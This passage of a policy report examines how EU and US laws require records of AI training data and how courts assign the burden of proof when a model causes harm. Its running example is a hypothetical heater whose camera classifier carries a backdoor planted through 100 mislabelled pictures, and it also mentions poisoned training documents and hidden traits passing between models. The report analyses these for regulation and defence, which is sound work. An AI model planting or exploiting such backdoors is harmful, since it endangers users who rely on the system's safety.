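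The confidential record is more detailed. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI require it to cover the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and its measures for detecting unsuitable sources. The provider gives the record on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version. Free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

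Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to keep their documentation for ten years and protect it from unintended changes. This supports the first claim, that the record is authentic. The security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, goes beyond Article 53 by including checks of training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insiders.

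The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information, evaluate models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false or incomplete answer to a request can also lead to a fine, so misleading the AI Office is riskier for a provider than writing a vague model card. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

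### What the public summary contains

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider, including those of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. The summary covers all stages from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not documents that a system looks up while answering. The amount of detail depends on the source:

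- **Public datasets:** the provider names the large ones and describes the rest.
- **Scraped websites:** it lists the domains in the top 10% by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.
- **Licensed and private data:** it gives little detail, and names private datasets from third parties only if they are already publicly known.
- **Synthetic data:** it names the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market.
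- **Overall size:** it ticks one of three very broad ranges for each kind of data, such as text or images.

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer ones needed a summary when released. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, just before enforcement began. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December.

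OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was ready on time. It is dated 2 September, the day before the model, OpenAI's current flagship, went on the EU market. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. For the most relevant domains, it gives categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of domain names. This appears to fall short of the Commission's notice, which calls in a footnote for a list of names like "example.com". But the notice also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", so OpenAI can argue that categories are enough, and the AI Office will have to decide whether they are.

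Even a full list of domains would not reveal a small contamination. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, about 420,000 tokens, would make up 0.0000042% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's summary could be identical whether or not its data contained such documents. The section on illegal content mentions keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, but the summary does not cover poisoning or tampering, and the template does not require it to.

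The summary is more useful for tracing one model's influence on another. OpenAI discloses that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of Astra's synthetic data, and that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. If someone found a hidden trait in GPT-5.4, outsiders would know that Astra was trained on GPT-5.4's output. They would also have some reason to think subliminal learning had not passed the trait on, since the effect mostly requires a shared base model. But OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name.

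The template might also have exposed the base model that Cursor left out of its launch post. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, and must then name the original in its summary. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2, as VentureBeat reported, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Kimi's. Cursor would have been well over the threshold, provided that Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model. The company that fine-tuned its programming assistant on only 70,000 examples would almost certainly be below the threshold and owe no summary.

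### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, would probably cover the programming assistant. It applies to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and its definition of modification expressly includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. It also covers systems released since January 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve topics for the "high-level summary" that developers must post on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it was collected, how the developer cleaned it, and whether any of it is synthetic.

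The company could comply by writing that it bought 50,000 coding examples from a contractor and generated 20,000 with a chatbot. This would be true even with the ten poisoned examples among the 50,000. The summary supports the second claim only for whole categories of data, since a reader could notice that a type of data was missing but not that one file was. The item on cleaning is relevant to the third claim, but a developer only has to describe the cleaning, not show that it worked.

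The leading companies have set a low standard for detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It mentions "a variety of techniques" for cleaning data. It gives 2021 as the year OpenAI first used the datasets for development, although GPT-3 came out in 2020. The date may refer only to data behind later systems, but the summary does not explain this. The law firm Goodwin (2026) considers Anthropic's document more structured and expects other developers to model their disclosures on these two.

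AB 2013 has no penalty clause, but California's Attorney General can enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Nobody routinely checks whether developers' training data summaries are true.

### Audits and security guidance

Other state laws approach the problem through audits and safety plans. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 concern AI auditors and audits rather than training data itself. They cover pipeline records only where an auditor needs them, for example to test a developer's claim that nobody can change a dataset without approval. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents, so the state would learn of a poisoned dataset only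 if it led to a reportable incident.

The best instructions on contamination are in voluntary guidance. In their data security guidance of May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to track where data came from, sign it, and consider requiring suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly have signed such a certificate for the programming assistant's file, because nobody yet knew about the ten examples. The certificate would still help if one of the supplier's sources were already on a list of compromised datasets.

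ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security, calls for developers to record the source of public training data, such as the address of each scraped page, and when they obtained it. The reason is that people usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. If researchers later report that an attacker controlled a website during a certain week, the developer can check whether it collected anything from that site then. The standard also covers hashes for model components and a log of changes to system prompts, so it supports the first and fifth claims as well as the second.

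| Rule | Who is covered | What they must record | Who sees it | Who verifies it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10–12 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data origin and preparation, operating logs, security measures | Authorities on request, outside assessors for some systems | Often only the provider, but authorities can inspect the data | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
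| AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | Providers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Data provenance, size, selection and filtering | AI Office and national authorities on request | AI Office, if it chooses to investigate | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers of general-purpose models | Summary by type of source | The public | AI Office checks that the template is filled in correctly | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
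| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use in California | Summary on twelve topics | The public | Nobody routinely | $2,500 per violation, under another law |
| NSA guidance | Any organisation, voluntarily | Provenance, hashes, signatures | Whoever the organisation chooses | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Data sources and dates, hashes, prompt changes | Whoever the organisation chooses | Nobody, unless a customer or certifier requires it | None |

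Unlike China's standard, the laws in the table don't require anyone to read a fixed number of training examples. They also don't require anyone to prove that the weights came from the declared data.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that even these summaries reveal too much. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The company argued that datasets are valuable because competitors don't know about them, and that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague. A day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

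In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described the industry in general without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. In response to xAI's claim that the law was vague, he noted that its own complaint used the word "dataset" throughout without difficulty. The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly, and found only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. He was not persuaded by the argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from a summary of training data, but he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to.

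xAI appealed. California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

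The Institute for Law & AI argues in California's favour that trade secrecy is easier to claim for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general information, and that AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary. This is a good legal argument, but it depends on the law requiring little disclosure. As PYMNTS observes, the statute does not define how much detail is enough. A cautious developer therefore has every reason to keep its summary general.

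The Commission deliberately made a similar compromise to protect trade secrets. Its template does not require disclosure of the exact mix of data, and it requires the least detail about licensed and private datasets. This makes some sense for copyright, because an owner who signed a licence already knows about it, but it is unfortunate for integrity, because the public learns almost nothing about a file bought from a vendor, like the one with the ten poisoned examples.

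Publishing every domain that a developer crawls would also create a security risk, because an attacker could look for expiring ones to buy. The top 10% by size probably consists mostly of large, active sites, so publishing them adds little risk. The list leaves out the small sites that are easiest to take over, but this also means that nobody outside the company can warn it when one of them changes hands. The confidential documentation is a better place for such details, since Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

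Regulators could strengthen the public summary by adding a field for the Merkle root of the training data. Competitors would learn nothing useful from the root, but an authority that later demanded the data could check the files it received against it. The authority would still need a rerun of part of the training or a hardware report to connect those files to the model's weights.

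## The burden of proof when a model causes harm

Regulators will probably never read most of the records that these laws require, but a court may have to read them if a model injures someone. The case can then depend on who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence leaves the court unsure. A court can lighten a claimant's burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact it treats as proved unless the other side disproves it.

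In a hypothetical case, Anna buys an electric heater advertised as switching itself off when anything flammable gets too close. A small model decides when to do this by sorting pictures from a built-in camera into "clear" and "blocked". The manufacturer trained it on 200,000 labelled pictures from a data vendor. One of the vendor's annotators deliberately labelled 100 pictures as "clear", although each showed a blanket with the same zigzag pattern lying against a heater. Anna's blanket has that pattern. It slides onto her heater, the heater stays on, and she suffers burns. Neither she nor the manufacturer knows about the 100 pictures.

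### What Anna has to prove in the European Union

Anna's claim falls under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) if her heater came onto the market on or after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability, so Anna has to prove that the heater was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

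A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test applies to the heater rather than to how the manufacturer made it, so Anna doesn't need to know that the training data contained poison. She must prove that the heater's failure caused her burns, but not that the 100 pictures caused the failure. The limits of data attribution therefore matter less here than one might expect.

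For the same reason, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving it was careful. Even if it checked samples of the pictures, signed every file and hired an auditor, it has to pay if the heater was defective and burned Anna. The manufacturer can use evidence of a good process only to dispute the defect or the causal link, to support one of a few defences, or to recover the money from a supplier.

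The directive covers software however the developer supplies it, so it would apply to a model that Anna used over the internet. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. So the business whose login page the programming assistant left open to attack would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about fault.

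### Getting hold of the manufacturer's records

Anna has her medical records, the damaged heater and the advertisement, but the manufacturer has nearly all the other evidence. Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, which is a lower threshold than proving it. Her burns, the advertised cut-off and a fire report finding that the blanket was on the heater would probably be enough.

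The order covers only relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" that is necessary and proportionate. Anna's lawyer should ask for the heater's log from that evening, the version of the model it was running, the tests with blankets and other fabrics, and complaints from other buyers. A request for all 200,000 pictures would be harder to justify at this stage, since she doesn't have to explain why the model failed.

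The recitals (opening explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has, so raw logs alone may not satisfy a disclosure order. The court can also require the company to present evidence in a way that is easy to understand. To protect trade secrets, it can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or have parts of the text blacked out.

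The manufacturer can also ask for evidence, such as the remains of the blanket. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the vendor holds the records of who labelled which picture, Anna would have to rely on national law to get them. If the manufacturer's contract lets it demand those records from the vendor, she could argue that they are at the manufacturer's disposal, though the directive doesn't settle this.

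### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

Under Article 10, the court presumes that the heater was defective in any of three situations:

- **The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.** If it has the heater's log but refuses to hand it over, Anna no longer has to prove the defect.
- **The product breaks a mandatory safety rule.** The rule must be meant to protect against the kind of damage that Anna suffered. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging function that the law requires. A missing public summary of training data would probably not count, because that duty mainly serves copyright owners.
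- **The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.** The recitals mention a glass bottle that explodes. A heater that stays on under a blanket, when its advertising promised the opposite, seems to fit.

Once Anna has established a defect, by proof or presumption, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. Burns from a heater that failed to switch off meet this condition.

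The case would be harder if the fire had destroyed the heater's memory and nobody knew how the blanket had been lying. Article 10(4) then helps if Anna faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. She has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. This can be considerably easier than meeting the high degree of probability that national courts often require. If four other buyers had reported heaters that stayed on near fabric, and Anna's expert had got another heater of the same version to classify several patterned blankets as "clear", a court could well decide that a defect was likely.

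The recitals name machine learning as a source of such complexity. Anna would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she would not have to prove it or explain how the model works. She would still have to show likelihood, so a mere suspicion that the training data was bad would not be enough. EU lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid fully reversing the burden of proof.

### How provenance evidence can rebut a presumption

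The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. Its best evidence would be a trustworthy log showing that the heater had switched off ten minutes before the fire. Anna would naturally suspect that the manufacturer had rewritten the log after hearing from her, and a signature made by hardware that the manufacturer can't edit would address that suspicion.

Records of the model's weights are useful in a more limited way. If the hash of the weights in Anna's heater matches that of a version the manufacturer still has, the manufacturer can repeat the situation with exactly the same model. This may help Anna more than the manufacturer. Testers have to guess a backdoor's trigger before release, but after the accident they know that a particular blanket was on a particular heater, and they can try it. A saved copy of the camera's picture would be better still, and more useful to the court than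 a long history of the training data.

Evidence that the training data was clean does little to rebut a demonstrated failure, because a heater whose model was trained on perfect data can still be defective. This evidence matters when the claimant's case rests on the data. If a buyer argued that his heater was probably defective because the manufacturer had used a dataset with a known backdoor, proof that the dataset was not in the training run would remove the basis for his argument.

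Proof that one heater is defective may also help buyers of other heaters. According to the recitals, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Heaters with identical model weights and settings seem to form such a series. But lawmakers linked the rule to products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might not extend it to heaters.

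### The defences

Article 11 lists the circumstances in which the manufacturer escapes liability, and it has to prove them itself. Two matter for a poisoned model.

The manufacturer can normally argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Signed records of the released weights would be excellent evidence for this. But the defence does not cover defects in software the manufacturer still controls, and control includes the ability to supply updates. If the heater downloads updates from the manufacturer, the company remains responsible for any poisoning they introduce. In Anna's case the defence would fail anyway, because the backdoor was there from the start.

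The other defence applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what this manufacturer knew or could afford. Here, a person could have opened any of the 100 pictures and seen that the label was wrong. A manufacturer might still cite the research showing that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but in that research the attacker trains the model.

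In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on an earlier law, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk merely because the producer could not find it in a particular item. Data poisoning is also a known risk that is hard to find in a particular dataset. The judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU, and the new directive is worded somewhat differently, but the reasoning, if followed, would make the defence very hard to use.

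The relevant knowledge may also keep growing after the sale. The directive refers to the time of sale "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. On a strict reading, a manufacturer that can still update its heaters in 2029 has to keep up with the detection methods of 2029. It would then need the old data and weights to recheck them. Member States may keep existing rules that exclude this defence and add new ones for particular kinds of product.

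### The annotator's crime and the vendor's share

Under Article 13, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal caused the problem if a defect also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. Anna's own negligence could reduce her compensation, for example if she had ignored an update that would have fixed the fault.

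After paying Anna, the manufacturer can pursue other companies that are liable for the same damage, including the maker of a defective component. It is unclear whether the vendor counts as the maker of a component. The European Union's definition of a component includes intangible items and raw materials integrated into the product, and training data is in some sense a raw material of the model. But the pictures are not in the heater, and the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this right against the vendor, and should have a contract in which the vendor guarantees its data.

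The manufacturer would also have to show that the bad pictures came from this vendor. With a complete record of the data, including who made each label, it could retrain the model without a particular annotator's work and show that the fault disappears. Without such a record, the vendor could blame another dataset or the base model.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so there may be nobody to sue if the base model came free from a volunteer. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

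Anna has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. A manufacturer that deletes its training records two years after the product goes on the market may therefore have to defend claims without them for another eight years.

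### The same case under US negligence law

If Anna lived in the United States, her lawyer would probably also plead strict product liability, which most states recognise. American courts often treat an item that departs from its intended design more strictly than a flaw in the design itself. A poisoned model fits neither category neatly, because the manufacturer never intended the fault but every heater has it. Anna might therefore also claim negligence.

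She would then have to prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. The central question would be whether the manufacturer's process was careful enough, whereas under the EU directive a careful process was no excuse.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if

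B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the chance that a purchased dataset contains a dangerous backdoor is 1 in 1,000, and the injuries would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $20,000. Reading all 200,000 pictures at 30 seconds each takes about 1,670 hours, or $100,000 at $60 an hour, so the manufacturer was not negligent in failing to read them all.

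Rechecking a random 5% of the labels costs only $5,000. The sample would contain about five of the 100 bad pictures on average, and at least one more than 99% of the time. A reviewer might mistake a few wrong labels for ordinary errors, so suppose the check exposes the attack half the time. The check then prevents $10,000 of expected loss for $5,000, so a reasonable company would do it. The figures are invented, and a real jury would rarely calculate so precisely, but they show why records of such checks matter. A manufacturer with a dated report of the 5% check has a strong defence even if the check missed the poison, though the report would not help it under the EU directive.

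Following common practice is good but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most tugboat operators did not supply radios. An AI company could likewise be negligent for skipping a cheap and effective check, even if the whole industry skipped it.

Anna also has to prove that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. She now needs to know about the 100 pictures, because she must show that the missing check would probably have exposed them. The manufacturer can argue that the annotator's crime was the real cause. This argument succeeds only if the crime was not the kind of act the manufacturer should have guarded against, but official guidance has warned about poisoned data for years.

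| Evidence | Its value under the EU directive | Its value in a US negligence case |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a check on 5% of the labels | Doesn't excuse a defective heater | Strong evidence of reasonable care |
| Heater's log and camera picture | Can prove or disprove the defect and the causal link | Can prove or disprove that the heater caused the burns |
| Name of the annotator for each label | Helps the manufacturer recover money from the vendor | Can show which precaution would have prevented the injury |
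| Research on detecting backdoors | Bears on whether anyone could have discovered the defect | Bears on which precautions were reasonable |

### When the accident speaks for itself

A US claimant who doesn't know what went wrong may be able to use res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless.

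In a common American version, the claimant has to show that:

1. This kind of accident doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence.
2. The evidence sufficiently rules out other responsible causes, including the acts of the claimant and third parties.
3. The negligence falls within the defendant's duty to the claimant.

In most states, the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to.

The doctrine fits a poisoned model poorly. Careful developers can also release a model with a backdoor, so the accident is weak evidence of carelessness. The second condition is also hard to meet, since the fault could have come from the vendor, the producer of the base model or an intruder. Anna's chances would be better if the heater had failed near every blanket, because ordinary testing should have found that fault.

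### Lost and deleted records

Suppose the manufacturer deletes the training pictures before Anna's lawyer can examine them. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the information for current or expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, but no more than necessary. Severe sanctions require proof that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. With that proof, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

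The date of deletion therefore matters. If the manufacturer deleted the pictures in 2028 under an ordinary storage policy and first heard of a burn in 2029, it has probably broken no rule. If automatic deletion continued after Anna's lawyer wrote to the manufacturer, the judge can act. The severe sanctions would normally require that an employee deleted the pictures to hide them, not just through carelessness.

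The EU presumption for failing to disclose evidence doesn't mention intent, so it is stricter in that respect. But it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which arguably excludes files deleted years earlier. The directive leaves other sanctions for non-disclosure to national law.

### The changing rules in Europe

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they have moved at different speeds. In general, one private party can't rely on a directive against another, so a claimant in a country that is late may have to use the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Even laws passed on time will differ on matters such as the standard of proof and the defence based on scientific knowledge. A lawyer with an Italian client would also have to consult Legislative Decree 160/2026.

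The EU has abandoned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and which would have helped people who have to prove fault. According to its recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, the opacity of some AI systems can make fault and causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

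Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the withdrawn proposal. Axel Voss, who led work on it in the legal affairs committee, opposed the withdrawal, while the proposal's opponents thought it was too soon after the first liability law for a second. The opponents are right about Anna, who has a claim under the new directive. But that directive doesn't help a job applicant whom a poisoned model rejects because of her surname, since the damage it covers doesn't include discrimination alone.

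Great Britain may also change its rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* project, which reviews the law for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission proposes to extend strict liability to software and AI systems and expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027. Until Parliament acts, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force in Great Britain. Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out that British companies that sell software to EU consumers may also face the EU rules.

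The most original proposal is for cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. As Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes it, the defendant would either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of rebutting a presumption of defect. If D is the full damages, c the extra cost of fighting and q the chance of failing to rebut the presumption, a manufacturer that cares only about money would fight if

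q × D + c < 0.5 × D

If fighting added no cost, the manufacturer would fight when it thought its chance of losing, q, was below 50%. If fighting cost 20% of the damages, that threshold would fall to 30%. Good records would lower q for a manufacturer with a safe product, so they would help it decide to fight. The calculation ignores that a court might adjust the 50%.

Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) describes this presumption as narrower than the EU's. It would apply only if the defendant had the better access to information and putting the burden on the defendant was fair. The Law Commission doesn't propose a presumption of causation, but it asks for views on one.

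Evidence of process could matter more in Britain than in the EU. Under one of seven proposed principles, a product would be defective if the producer could reasonably have removed or materially reduced a risk without losing the product's benefits, taking cost and feasibility into account. This resembles the calculation about rechecking labels in the negligence case. However, a product that failed any one of the seven would be defective, so a manufacturer could prove that further checks were too expensive and still lose on another principle. Mondaq calls this an important departure from the EU approach, while Legal 500 expects much the same overall effect because EU product safety rules contain similar principles.

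English negligence law would still apply alongside the statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how existing private law applies to new technology, has drafted a statement on AI harms. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*, the draft starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility must fall on people or companies, and the Taskforce expects contracts to settle many commercial disputes. Those disputes would probably include a claim by the programming assistant's customer.

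### Presuming that a developer used a work

Copyright owners want a different presumption, about the training data itself. A novelist who suspects that a model learned from her book usually can't prove it by testing the finished model. Three proposals would move some or all of that burden to the developer:

- **France:** senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which courts would presume that an AI provider had used a work if some indication made this plausible. The provider could then prove otherwise.
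- **European Parliament:** in a 2026 resolution, the Parliament asked for a rebuttable presumption of use where a provider fails to meet its transparency duties. The resolution has no binding force.
- **United States:** the TRAIN Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. A developer that failed to comply would face a presumption that it had copied the work.

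These proposals concern whether the developer used the book, so the developer would not need to show what influence it had on the model. A log of the training data would settle the question, provided it had no gaps. A cryptographic proof that one exact file was absent would not be enough, because the developer might have trained on another edition or on long extracts.

The American bill and the European Parliament's proposal penalise conduct that the developer can avoid. The French bill is harder on a developer that is innocent but has poor records. If its model can summarise a famous novel because thousands of reviews discuss the plot, a court might find it plausible that the developer used the book, and the developer would then have to prove that the book itself was not in the training data. This risk would depend largely on how strong an indication the courts required.

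### Who should bear the burden

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. Anna can't inspect the manufacturer's data, and she can't afford to train another model. The manufacturer can also insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives this as part of the original reasoning for strict liability in Britain. Existing law has not solved the problem of evidence. The Law Commission reports that claimants may face significant hurdles in complex technical cases.

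Developers can reply that nobody can prove the absence of contamination, and the limits of data inspection and model testing support this argument. A rule that made developers pay unless they proved their data harmless would in effect make every developer automatically liable, leaving them little reason to inspect their data carefully.

But the EU directive doesn't require that proof. The manufacturer can rebut a presumption by showing that the heater works properly in the circumstances of the accident, or that something else started the fire. Both are ordinary factual questions. The objection is much stronger against a presumption that the data was contaminated, especially if a claimant could trigger it on suspicion alone.

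More seriously, disclosure rules may discourage developers from keeping records. If the manufacturer never records who labelled which picture, it has nothing to hand over, and the court can't presume a defect from its failure to disclose. Frank internal criticism is also risky, because if an engineer wrote in a safety case review that there were too few blanket tests, Anna's American lawyer would show the review to the jury.

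Several rules, however, encourage companies to keep records. A claimant who finds few records can more easily argue that proof is excessively difficult, though she must still show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer needs records to prove its defences and recover money from the vendor, and in the United States it also needs them to show reasonable care. A company with a good process therefore has more to gain from keeping records than one with a poor process, but claimants need records most when the process was poor.

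Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making a missing record count against the company that should have kept it. The EU directive already works this way for operating logs that the law requires, because a product without the means to keep them breaks a mandatory safety rule. To extend this clearly to training records, lawmakers would have to list a few that a manufacturer must keep for ten years, such as the hash and source of each dataset and the hash of each released model. Anna's manufacturer could easily produce these and would not have to prove that all 200,000 pictures were harmless.
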